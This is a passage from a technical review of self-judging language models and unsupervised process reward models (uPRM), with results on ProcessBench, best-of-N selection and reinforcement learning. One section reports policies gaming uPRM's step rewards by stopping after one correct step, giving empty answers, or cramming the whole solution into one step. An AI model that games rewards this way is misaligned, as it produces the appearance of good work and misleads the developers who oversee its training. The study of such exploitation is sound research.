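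However, markers can form a pattern without being accurate. In preliminary experiments, the joint score was spuriously high when the markers placed the first error at step 1 in every solution, or showed no errors in any solution. After a dozen solutions marked only with "+", the judge is likely to continue with "+" whatever the next step contains. A verifier trained to maximise this score could learn to give every solution the same label.

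The correction is a penalty on batches with too many of these two labels. Each solution with T steps gets a weight:

W = 1 + log √(T + 1)

The weight is larger for longer solutions, which have more possible positions for the first error. Gadetsky and colleagues add up the weights of all solutions labelled "first error at step 1" or "no error". If this total exceeds 75% of the weight of the whole batch, they divide the excess by the number of solutions and subtract the result from the joint score.

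For example, 13 solutions with six steps each have a weight of 1.97 each and 25.6 in total, so the limit is 19.2. If all 13 have the same label, the excess is 6.4 and the penalty is 0.49. If only nine have that label, their weight is 17.8, which is below the limit, so there is no penalty.

The correction can penalise accurate labels because both labels count towards the same limit. If a generator gets 80% of its solutions entirely right, accurate labels would put an average batch over the limit. This matters less in Gadetsky and colleagues' experiments because most of the training solutions contain errors. They also tried other limits and found no significant difference in performance. A developer training on a strong generator's solutions might still need a different limit.

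### Training the verifier

uPRM, a fine-tuned copy of the judge, reads a solution with a special token after each step. Its output layer uses the hidden state at that token to calculate the probability that the step is correct. Multiplying these probabilities as in the table gives a probability for each position of the first error.

The methods in the previous section fix the self-labels before training. uPRM instead uses reinforcement learning. For each solution in a batch, it samples a position from its current probabilities. The judge scores the whole set of positions, and training makes a position more likely if it scored better than expected.

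If the verifier starts by giving each of the four possibilities in the table a probability of 0.25, the expected score is −1.70. An error at step 2 scores 1.24 above this, so training makes it more likely. An error at step 1 scores 0.60 below it and becomes less likely. With joint scoring, the update also includes each label's effect on the scores of later solutions. A small extra network predicts those later scores, and the update uses only the difference between the actual scores and its prediction.

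The full objective also rewards uncertainty:

maximise: expected joint score + γ × average entropy of the verifier's probabilities

The entropy term stops the verifier from becoming certain too early, and γ sets its strength. If the judge scored each solution separately, the best probability for position j would be proportional to exp(S(j)/γ). With γ = 1, the verifier would reproduce the judge's probabilities of 0.10, 0.63, 0.108 and 0.162, as if it had trained on soft labels. With γ = 3, the probabilities would be flatter, at about 0.20, 0.37, 0.20 and 0.23.

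This formula doesn't hold for joint scoring, because each label changes the scores of the others. When Gadetsky and colleagues set γ to 1, the verifier's entropy fell almost to zero within 400 updates. This run reached the highest joint scores, but they warn that the verifier may have learned spurious patterns in the score instead of how to find errors. With γ = 9, the probabilities stayed nearly uniform. They chose γ = 3 from the training curves, which doesn't require correctness labels.

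Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 GPUs, with an average of 13 solutions per batch. Supervised training on the same data took about 4.25 hours. Only training uses joint scoring, and the trained uPRM reads one solution at a time.

### Where the training solutions came from

The training solutions come from PRM800K, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI created for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It contains 800,000 human labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Gadetsky and colleagues ignored the labels, but human labels had already influenced which solutions were in the dataset. Lightman and colleagues mainly selected solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from their best verifier at the time. They needed known answers to identify the wrong solutions and human labels to train the verifier that scored them.

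This selection gave uPRM many difficult errors to learn from. A developer without known answers couldn't select solutions this way, so the method might work less well on an unselected sample.

The solutions also came from a version of GPT-4 rather than from the Qwen model that judged them, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when a model judges its own solutions.

### Finding errors

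The most direct test of uPRM uses *ProcessBench*, a benchmark of 3,400 solutions by 12 language models (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or confirmed that there was none. The problems come from four datasets, ranging from grade-school maths (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH).

The main measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, 2ab / (a + b). Here a is the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier finds the exact position of the first error, and b is the share of fully correct solutions in which it finds no error. F1 is low if either accuracy is low, so a verifier that accepts every solution scores zero.

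Gadetsky and colleagues compared uPRM with the original judge, which scored each solution separately and chose the position with the highest S(j).

| Dataset | Judge: faulty / correct solutions | Judge: F1 | uPRM: faulty / correct solutions | uPRM: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37% / 75% | 49.8 | 44% / 89% | 58.3 |
| MATH | 33% / 61% | 42.8 | 41% / 72% | 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 22% / 46% | 29.4 | 35% / 55% | 42.7 |
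| Omni-MATH | 19% / 44% | 26.6 | 34% / 48% | 39.8 |

uPRM was better on both kinds of solution in all four datasets, and its F1 improved most on the olympiad problems. Its accuracy there was still low. On Omni-MATH, it located the first error in only about a third of the faulty solutions and wrongly reported an error in about half of the correct ones.

Some ProcessBench problems may have appeared in uPRM's training data, because PRM800K includes 4,500 problems from the MATH test set, which ProcessBench also uses. Zheng and colleagues removed the shared problems when they trained their own verifier on PRM800K, but Gadetsky and colleagues don't report doing so. This overlap can't explain the larger gains on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, because PRM800K contains only MATH problems.

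Gadetsky and colleagues attribute the improvement to joint scoring. Their comparison doesn't fully establish this, because uPRM differs from the judge in two ways: it learned from joint scores, and it had 1,000 training updates on maths solutions. Training a second verifier on separate scores would show how much each difference contributed.

The judge's underlying model can also do much better than the baseline suggests. Zheng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write a critique of each solution eight times and took the majority verdict. Its F1 was 69.3 on GSM8K, 53.3 on MATH, 45.0 on OlympiadBench and 41.3 on Omni-MATH. These scores are all higher than uPRM's, though by less than 2.5 points on the last three datasets. uPRM comes close to these results without writing critiques, so its main advantage over the original model may be speed. There is no evidence here that uPRM can find errors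 the original model would miss when given time to reason.

Human labels still gave better results. Zheng and colleagues' verifier, a 7-billion-parameter maths model trained on PRM800K's labels, had an average F1 of 56.5, against 48.4 for uPRM. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also describes human step labels as particularly important for this benchmark, and reports a very low F1 for a different verifier trained on pseudo-labels (automatically generated substitutes).

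### Choosing between answers

A verifier that scores steps needs a rule for turning those scores into one score for the whole answer. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct. Gadetsky and colleagues use only the last step's probability, which can reflect earlier mistakes because it is computed from the whole solution. If a verifier gave three steps scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, multiplication would give 0.162 and the last-step rule would give 0.6. In tests with four generators, the average accuracy of the selected answers differed by at most one percentage point between the two rules.

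uPRM was most useful with small generators. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's average accuracy on three maths benchmarks rose from 14.6% with one response to 31.7% with 256. The best result came from a tree search, in which uPRM scores partial solutions and the system continues the promising ones. For this generator, the search was 6.9 percentage points better than majority voting, which returns the most common final answer and needs no verifier. With larger generators, majority voting was harder to beat and the tree search performed worse.

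Gadetsky and colleagues then compared uPRM with nine supervised verifiers. One was its "supervised twin", which had the same base model and training solutions but learned from PRM800K's human labels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight answers to each question, and each verifier chose one. The average accuracy was 60.1% with uPRM and 60.0% with the twin. A perfect verifier would have reached 69.1%, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the eight.

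Best-of-8 selection hardly distinguishes between any of the verifiers, so this result is only weak evidence that human labels add nothing. The table compares some of their accuracies with their average F1 on ProcessBench.

| Verifier | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | 60.0% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 60.4% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 60.8% |
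| uPRM | 48.4 | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 60.4% |

The best and worst verifiers in this table are 30 points apart on ProcessBench but only 0.4 percentage points apart in best-of-8 selection. Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that a verifier can be useful without locating errors precisely. But best-of-8 selection may also be unable to detect real differences between verifiers. The comparison doesn't include majority voting or a randomly chosen answer, so it is unclear how much any verifier helped.

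### Using uPRM as a reward

Training a policy on step scores requires a way to combine them into rewards. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that the standard approach, adding up the rewards of the current and later steps, quickly made training collapse. In their example, the verifier gave high scores to introductory "thinking" steps and low scores to faulty solution steps, so the policy could increase its reward by writing the introduction and never solving the problem.

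Their alternative, called PURE, bases the reward on the worst step. If three steps have rewards of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, the sum is 1.8 and the minimum is 0.3. Adding two more steps with a reward of 0.9 doubles the sum to 3.6 but leaves the minimum unchanged. In practice, PURE uses a weighted sum in which low rewards count far more than high ones. With Gadetsky and colleagues' setting, the weighted sum for the three steps is about 0.32.

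Gadetsky and colleagues trained three policies with PURE on the harder problems in MATH, running each setup three times. They compared uPRM with its supervised counterpart and with a reward for matching the known final answer. The table gives the average accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

| Policy | Known final answers | uPRM | Supervised twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 47.3% | 45.8%* |
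| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | 54.3% | Collapsed too early to test |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | 48.6%* | Collapsed too early to test |

*Measured at the last saved checkpoint before the policy began to exploit the verifier.

For the smallest policy, rewards from uPRM led to results about four percentage points better than rewards based on known answers. The gains for the other two policies were under two points, and results on single benchmarks often varied by about a point between runs. A reward for each step may also help a policy learn faster. Using a verifier trained on human labels, Cheng and colleagues matched the results of final-answer rewards in 30% of the training steps. Some of uPRM's advantage might therefore disappear with longer training.

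### The runs that policies still exploited

Both Qwen2.5-Math policies completed training on uPRM's rewards without any sign of exploiting them. Qwen2.5-7B began to exploit them after about 100 of the 532 updates, by writing one correct step and then stopping. When asked to find a coefficient of a parabola that passes through two given points, it wrote only that it would start by using those points. uPRM gave this response a reward of 0.98.

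PURE may encourage this behaviour. It uses the minimum of the step rewards, so an extra step can lower the reward but never raise it, and a single safe step earns a higher reward than a full solution with one doubtful step. uPRM estimates whether each step is correct, but it isn't trained to check whether the solution is finished.

Policies exploited the supervised twin sooner and more crudely. Qwen2.5-7B began producing empty or almost empty responses after about 30 updates, and the twin gave them a reward of around 0.65. Rewarding the policy for correct final answers on 10% of the data didn't reliably help with either verifier. In one comparison, with the twin and the smallest policy, exploitation began earlier. In all these cases, responses suddenly became much shorter, so a developer could notice the problem without correctness labels.

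To find out why uPRM was harder to exploit, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another verifier on uPRM's labels with ordinary supervised learning. When they used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, the policy no longer produced empty responses but put its entire solution into one long step. This suggests that the type of exploitation depends more on the labels than on how the verifier learns from them. A solution written as one step can still be correct, but the verifier can't check its steps individually.

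These results don't show that self-labels generally make a verifier harder to exploit than human labels do. Cheng and colleagues also trained their verifier on PRM800K's human labels, and used it with PURE to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their best policy came from combining the verifier's rewards with final-answer rewards on 10% of the data. Gadetsky and colleagues' twin collapsed with the same policy and the same mixture of rewards. The two verifiers have different base models and training procedures, and these differences may explain the twin's failure better than human labels do. Gadetsky and colleagues don't report the twin's ProcessBench scores, which would have shown whether it was otherwise a good verifier.

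All the tests of uPRM used maths problems, whose solutions divide naturally into steps that are either right or wrong. An essay or a long software task may not have a clear "first error" to predict. The method also needs a judge that can assess individual steps and read many solutions at once. Gadetsky and colleagues suggest using a stronger model as the judge and a smaller one as the verifier, but they did not test this.

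## When a model's judgement of its own answers is informative

uPRM could learn to find errors because its judge's scores already carried some information about where the errors were. A model's scores for its own answers often carry much less, because the model tends to find its own mistakes plausible. How much they carry depends on the task, the size and training of the model, and whose answers it is judging.

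### The minimum condition

Suppose that a share p of a generator's answers is correct, and that the judge accepts correct answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b (its false-positive rate). Correct accepted answers then make up a share pa of all answers, and wrong accepted ones a share (1 − p)b. The share of accepted answers that is correct is:

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Keeping only the answers that a model judges correct raises the share of correct answers only if the model says yes to correct answers more often than to wrong ones. For example, if 30% of a model's answers are correct, and it says yes to 90% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are correct is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or 39%. This is higher than 30%, but most of the accepted answers are still wrong.

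Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by a/b, where a is the share of correct answers accepted and b is the share of wrong answers accepted. This ratio is 1.5 here. Accepting fewer wrong answers would help more than accepting the last few correct ones. If b fell from 0.6 to 0.3, 56% of accepted answers would be correct, compared with 42% if a rose from 0.9 to 1.

The judge's overall accuracy doesn't reliably show whether it meets this condition. The judge in the example classifies 55% of the answers correctly, while a judge that rejected every answer would classify 70% correctly but be useless as a filter. The results for uPRM's judge don't show whether it meets the condition either. It accepted 61% of the correct MATH solutions, but it may also have accepted the 67% of faulty ones in which it failed to locate the first error, so a could be lower than b.

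As with AUROC, mixing easy and hard questions can hide a failure to meet the condition. Suppose a generator gets an easy question right 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. A judge accepts 90% of answers to the easy question and 10% of answers to the hard one, whether they are right or wrong. Overall, a = 0.82 and b = 0.18, but a equals b for each question, so the judge is no help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

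With a yes/no score, a and b depend on the threshold. An AUROC above 0.5 guarantees that a exceeds b at some threshold, but not necessarily at a threshold of 0.5.

### The generation–verification gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure how much a judge improves a generator's answers. They call this the generation–verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f)

Here f is the generator, g is the judge, and J is the average quality of the answers, which in these experiments is accuracy. f[w] is the generator with each answer's probability multiplied by a weight w that depends on the judge's score. With a simple filter, w is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. In the example above, the gap is 0.39 − 0.30, or 0.09.

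A good generator leaves little room for improvement, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides each question's gap by 1 − p. The example's relative gap is 0.09 / 0.7, or 0.13. If p were 0.9 and the judge kept the same a and b, the gap would fall to 0.03 but the relative gap would rise to 0.31.

The experiments used base models (models without later training to follow instructions) from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and had up to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. In one method, the score was the model's probability of "Correct" as opposed to "Incorrect", which is essentially a yes/no score. In others, the model reasoned in writing before giving a verdict or a mark out of ten.

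On GSM8K and MATH, the relative gap from written judgements rose steadily with pretraining compute. Almost no method gave the smallest models a positive gap, even though they answered a fair number of questions correctly. Judging by probability was less dependable than judging in writing. It gave no positive gap for some medium-sized models, including Qwen-1.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters, while written judgements always gave one for medium and large models. This is a reason for caution when using yes/no scores as labels, since they come from the probability method.

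The absolute gap showed no similar trend. In one comparison using the probability of "Correct", the gap was 5.3 percentage points for Qwen-2 1.5B and 2.4 points for Qwen-2 72B. Song and colleagues reported results at the best-performing thresholds, which they needed known answers to identify. A developer without known answers might see smaller gains.

They also varied the sizes of the generator and the judge separately. The gap grew with a larger judge but shrank with a larger generator, because the larger generator's remaining errors were harder to detect. Replacing a self-judging model with a larger one makes both the generator and the judge larger, so self-judgement does not necessarily become more useful.

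The type of task mattered as much as the size of the model. The table shows Qwen-2's results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and on 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles, with gaps in percentage points.

| Model size | Factual questions: accuracy | Factual questions: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
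| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Song and colleagues expected little gain on factual questions, because recognising the right answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. Sudoku is the standard example of a problem that is easier to check than to solve, but only the largest models could take advantage of this. A smaller model may fail to apply the rules reliably even when the prompt explains them. Song and colleagues suspect that most models see many worked examples of checking maths in their original training, but few of checking sudoku.

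Training a model on the answers it accepts can also shrink the gap. When Song and colleagues did this with Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, or after one round with probability scores. The models' answers also became less varied, possibly because the models rejected correct answers that were rare.

### Early results on self-judgement

Much of the later work builds on experiments that Kadavath and colleagues ran in 2022 on models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each model answered questions in trivia, arithmetic, story completion, grade-school maths and programming, then judged whether its own answers were true or false.

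The larger models were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Answers that the 52-billion-parameter model scored above 0.5 were correct much more often than its answers overall, and this difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that self-judgement was improving faster than the answers themselves.

When the prompt contained no examples, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 0.5. Such scores make poor hard labels even if they rank answers well. A slight lean towards "True" can push nearly all of them above the threshold, so that a and b both approach 1.

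Putting 20 worked examples in the prompt mainly improved calibration rather than AUROC. Kadavath and colleagues took the examples and their correct verdicts from the test datasets, so a developer who copies this method needs a few correctness labels.

The model judged its short answers considerably better when it first saw five of its own answers to the question, including the one being judged. For example, when judging "James Monroe" as the third president of the United States, it also saw "Thomas Jefferson" twice, "John Adams" and "George Washington". This method requires no labels, though it helped less with maths solutions and code. Part of the benefit may come from repetition, since an answer that appears several times is more likely to be right. In that case, the score works partly like a majority vote.

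Answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers lie close to what it treats as the boundary between valid and invalid, or that the model is overconfident about them. A smaller model's mistakes may also be more obvious. Wrong answers are therefore particularly hard to detect when a model judges its own output.

### Comparison with answer likelihood

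Like Ren and colleagues, Phalod compared self-judgement with the likelihoods that a model already computes for its answers. The 2026 experiments used five open models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, the newest from 2025. The questions were multiple-choice, and each model's answer was the option with the highest average log-probability per token. The model then judged that answer true or false.

The table compares the AUROC of this judgement with that of two likelihood scores. Both scores convert the options' log-probabilities into a distribution over the options, but one averages the log-probabilities of each option's tokens and the other sums them. TinyLlama has 1.1 billion parameters, Phi-2 has 2.7 billion, and the other models' names include their sizes.

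| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Average likelihood | Total likelihood | Self-judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, TinyLlama | 27.9% | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 |
| ARC-Challenge, Phi-2 | 53.4% | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.2% | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2% | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| ARC-Challenge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 27.8% | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
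| TruthfulQA, TinyLlama | 26.5% | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| TruthfulQA, Phi-2 | 46.8% | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.9% | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 52.9% | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 40.1% | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

On ARC-Challenge, self-judgement was clearly better than total likelihood for three of the five models. On TruthfulQA, it was worse for all five. TinyLlama's self-judgements on TruthfulQA were worse than chance, so it usually gave its wrong answers higher scores than its right ones. A verifier trained on those scores would learn to do the same.

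A system that used Qwen2.5-7B's self-judgements to choose which questions to answer, while keeping its error rate at 10%, could answer 46% of the questions in ARC-Challenge but only 0.3% of those in TruthfulQA. With total likelihood instead, the figures were 33% and 12%.

The results for ARC-Challenge may overstate what self-judgement can do. Each model's answer was the option with the highest average log-probability, a method that can favour an option for its wording. A true/false question could then catch mistakes the model wouldn't have made if asked to answer normally. In addition, the total likelihood score applies to the options it ranks highest, which sometimes differ from those chosen by average log-probability.

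DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B's poor results also need cautious interpretation, because its developers trained it to reason at length before replying, but Phalod scored only the first token of its verdict. The results still show that a model's size is a poor guide to the quality of its yes/no scores, since Qwen2.5-7B is about as large and did far better.

### Recalling facts and recognising them

A model that has learned one of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA may give the wrong answer and then approve it. The contrast with ARC-Challenge fits a wider pattern. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found that verification improved answers more in maths and logic than in general knowledge, common sense and specialised science. The largest gains were in sudoku, logical formulas, GSM8K and competition maths.

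A model can sometimes recognise a fact that it can't recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied this by teaching invented facts to eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. For example, the models read several sentences stating that an invented substance cures an invented disease. They then had to name the cure, confirm the right cure when asked about it, and reject a wrong one.

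In all four model families, models learned to confirm and reject candidate answers before they learned to produce the correct one. When Davidson and colleagues continued training the models on unrelated facts, the ability to judge candidates also survived better than the ability to produce answers. So for facts a model has only partly learned, there is a period when its judgements are better than its answers.

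The wrong answers came from different sources in the two studies, which may explain the apparent conflict between this result and the near-zero gaps on Natural Questions. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false candidates, while Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers. A model has already given a relatively high probability to any wrong answer it writes, so that answer is likely to be harder for it to reject than a false candidate from elsewhere.

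Davidson and colleagues also tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, which were flagship models from OpenAI and Google. The questions covered share-index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models did best on well-documented facts and worst on lottery numbers. For facts between these extremes, they could often recognise a fact that they couldn't produce.

For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones. With p = 0.5, a = 0.8 and b = 0.12, 87% of accepted answers would be correct. This assumes that GPT 5.4 would reject its own wrong answers as often as it rejected the false scores it was shown. If it accepted half of its own wrong answers instead, 62% of accepted answers would be correct.

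Another of their tests suggests that near misses are harder to reject. They asked the models whether a song held a particular place in the American singles chart in a particular week. The models were more likely to accept a wrong song if it had held that place the week before or after than if it was a random song from the top ten. Smaller open models showed a similar weakness after training on a changed fact. They produced the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct.

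Raising the reasoning effort hardly changed the models' overall accuracy in judging statements, and it made the GPT 5.4 models accept more false statements as well as more true ones. Smaller versions of both flagship models lost more of the ability to reject false statements than of the ability to accept true ones, so a developer who uses one as a cheap judge should expect more false positives.

### Judging with the source text supplied

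One way to take memory out of the comparison is to give the model a passage that contains the answer. In *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, Bandyopadhyay (2026) had two models answer questions about a supplied passage and then judge their own answers. On three of four datasets, the models answered correctly more often than they judged correctly. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

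Bandyopadhyay also measured the models' attention, which determines how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the computation. While judging, the models attended to the passage three to five times less than while answering, and they attended very little to the proposed answer. This is only indirect evidence about how they reached their verdicts, but they were probably not checking the answers closely.

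A judge that is less accurate than the generator can still be useful. Suppose a generator gets 85% of its answers right, and the judge accepts 85% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The judge classifies only 81% of the answers correctly, but 92% of the answers it accepts are correct. Bandyopadhyay's comparison shows that judging isn't always easier than answering, but the verdicts may still be informative.

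A more direct test is whether a model can pick the best of its own answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, found that several open and commercial models were not reliably better at choosing among their answers than at producing them. If a model's chosen answers are right no more often than its first answers, the generation–verification gap is zero.

A model's ability to answer questions doesn't reliably indicate how well it can judge answers. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two abilities across 11 models and 21 tasks. They attribute this mainly to the judges' sensitivity to the particular response being judged, which means that two equally correct answers can receive different verdicts.

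### Judging itself, its family and other families

Lu and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons of how well models judge their own answers and those of other models. They tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine datasets. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, released in 2024 and 2025. Each judge reasoned in writing before deciding whether an answer was correct.

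Their main measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are correct (the formula at the start of the section) minus the generator's accuracy, p. It estimates the improvement from generating new answers until the judge accepts one. When they tried this with 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts, the measure predicted the actual improvement well. It can still overestimate the improvement when a judge mainly accepts answers to easy questions, as in the example with two questions.

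On average, models gained the least from judging their own answers, slightly more from judging those of other models in the same family, and the most from judging those of models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

Training for reasoning raised the average accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 35 percentage points, but it also raised their false-positive rate on their own answers. It reduced the gain from self-judgement but made judging other families' answers more useful.

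This appears to contradict Song and colleagues, who found larger gaps in models with more training compute. Part of the disagreement comes from the measures, since verifier gain is an absolute difference and Song and colleagues found a trend only in the relative gap. They also tested older base models. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check adds little. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This fits their explanation, though the phrases don't prove that the models really checked their work.

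Models may be better at judging other families' answers partly because of differences in ability. A strong model's average for other families includes many weaker generators, which make more mistakes and probably more obvious ones. Lu and colleagues therefore also measured how similar two models' solutions were, and found that the judge accepted wrong answers more often when the solutions were more similar. This supports the idea that models share blind spots, although similar models may also have similar ability. The section on surface features covers whether a judge also prefers its own style of writing.

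These results suggest that a strong reasoning model may not produce the best self-labels, because judging its own answers may add little to what it already did while answering. The same model could be much better at judging another model's answers.

### Predicting another judge's scores

Some research measures self-judgement by how well a model predicts another model's scores for its answers. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-Evaluation Elicitation, a method for improving these predictions. Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, answers an open-ended prompt and predicts the scores from 0 to 9 that GPT-5.4 will give the answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In one phase, reinforcement learning rewards both good scores and accurate predictions. In another, the model trains on GPT-5.4's actual scores,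 but not directly on the text of the answer.

Zhang and colleagues measure the match between predicted and actual marks as:

(1 − mean absolute error / 9)^γ

A perfect match scores 1, and a γ above 1 penalises large errors more heavily. Before training, the model scored between 0.50 and 0.70 on three benchmarks. After training on about 160 examples, it scored between 0.61 and 0.75. The improvement persisted when other models, not used in the training, gave the marks.

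These results don't show that the model can identify which of its answers are correct. If GPT-5.4 marks a fluent but wrong answer as 8 out of 9 for correctness, the model would score lower if it detected the mistake and predicted 2 than if it predicted 8. Agreement with other judges doesn't remove this problem, since they may overlook the same mistakes. Correctness is also only one of the five marks.

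A model can score fairly well without distinguishing good answers from bad ones, by always predicting marks near the average. Before training, the model's predictions were often too high, and they matched GPT-5.4's marks best on the benchmark where those marks were highest. A general tendency to predict high marks could explain part of that match. Testing whether the predictions track correctness would require comparing them with correctness labels, as Kadavath and colleagues did. Zhang and colleagues chose prompts with no single verifiable answer, so their experiment does not test this.

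### Training on self-judgements of puzzles and maths

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* directly compares training on self-labels with training on correctness labels. The models solved "Knights and Knaves" puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is who. Each puzzle has one solution, so a program can check every answer.

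The experiments used Gemma 3 models from 2025 with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. Each model wrote several answers to a puzzle and judged each one repeatedly. The researchers labelled an answer correct if the share of "correct" verdicts reached a threshold, and incorrect if the share of "incorrect" verdicts did. They discarded the other answers and trained the model with DPO on pairs of one answer labelled correct and one labelled incorrect. The 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts were more accurate than chance, and their accuracy rose with the threshold.

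The training puzzles had two or three people, while the test puzzles had up to eight. The table shows accuracy on the test puzzles, using the best of four thresholds for the self-labels.

| Model size | Before training | Self-labels | Correctness labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% |

For the two larger models, self-labels produced about 60% of the improvement from correctness labels. For the smallest model, they produced almost none at the best threshold, and the other three thresholds made it worse. A developer without correctness labels wouldn't know which threshold to choose.

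Self-labels can help even if many are wrong, because training on pairs depends on how often the better answer comes first. In the example at the start of the section, only 39% of accepted answers are correct, but so are just 10% of rejected ones. If a developer randomly pairs accepted and rejected answers to the same question, about 35% of the pairs have a correct answer preferred to a wrong one, and 6% have the reverse. In the other 59%, both answers are right or both are wrong. The ratio of properly ordered pairs to reversed ones is:

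a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a)) = (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.1) = 6

This ratio doesn't depend on p, so pairs can favour the correct answer even when the generator is usually wrong. But the calculation doesn't show how the two answers in the uninformative pairs relate to the judge's preferences.

Letting models revise their answers after a negative verdict helped the larger ones more. Using pairs of a rejected answer and its accepted revision, the 12-billion-parameter model reached 52.8%, close to the result with correctness labels. The smallest model did not improve, and often changed correct answers to wrong ones when revising.

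Repeating the procedure had limits. After three rounds of training on self-labels, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 44.1%, compared with 52.6% when correctness labels replaced the self-labels in the third round. Self-labels seemed to make the model more consistent at finding solutions it could already find, because they raised the chance that a single answer was right but hardly changed the chance that at least one of 32 was.

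The gains were much smaller outside these puzzles. Applying the same procedure to 20,000 prompts from OpenThoughts3 raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 75.8% to 77.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's from 73.5% to 76.0%. Accuracy barely changed on GSM8K, where both models were already close to 90%.

Many OpenThoughts3 prompts ask for proofs or scientific explanations, for which a flawed solution can look reasonable. The researchers suspect that the models couldn't reliably recognise such solutions. They couldn't confirm this, because the prompts have no automatically checkable answers and differ from the test problems. The gains from adding more self-labelled prompts tapered off at 40,000.

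## Why more data does not remove systematic label errors

More self-labels can improve a verifier only by bringing its output closer to the judge's average verdict on each kind of answer. If that average is wrong, more labels make the verifier repeat the error more consistently.

### What the verifier converges to

Suppose a verifier represents three answers identically, and their soft labels are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Its output, v, must then be the same for all three. The labels average 0.6, so the average loss is −[0.6 log v + 0.4 log(1 − v)], which is lowest at v = 0.6.

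The same holds in general. Let x stand for everything about a question and answer that the verifier can use, and let m(x) be the average self-label of answers with that x. The expected cross-entropy loss and its slope with respect to v are:

loss = −[m(x) log v + (1 − m(x)) log(1 − v)]

slope = (v − m(x)) / (v(1 − v))

The slope is negative when v is below m(x) and positive when v is above it, so the loss is lowest at v = m(x), the expected yes/no score given what the verifier can see. With hard labels, m(x) is the share of these answers labelled "correct". The calculation does not use the answers' actual correctness.

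If the verifier can use the full text and the judge always gets the same prompt, then the text determines the judge's score, and m(x) is that score. A sufficiently flexible verifier trained on enough data will therefore reproduce the judge, including its errors.

Let c(x) be the share of answers with a given x that are correct. The verifier's error has two parts:

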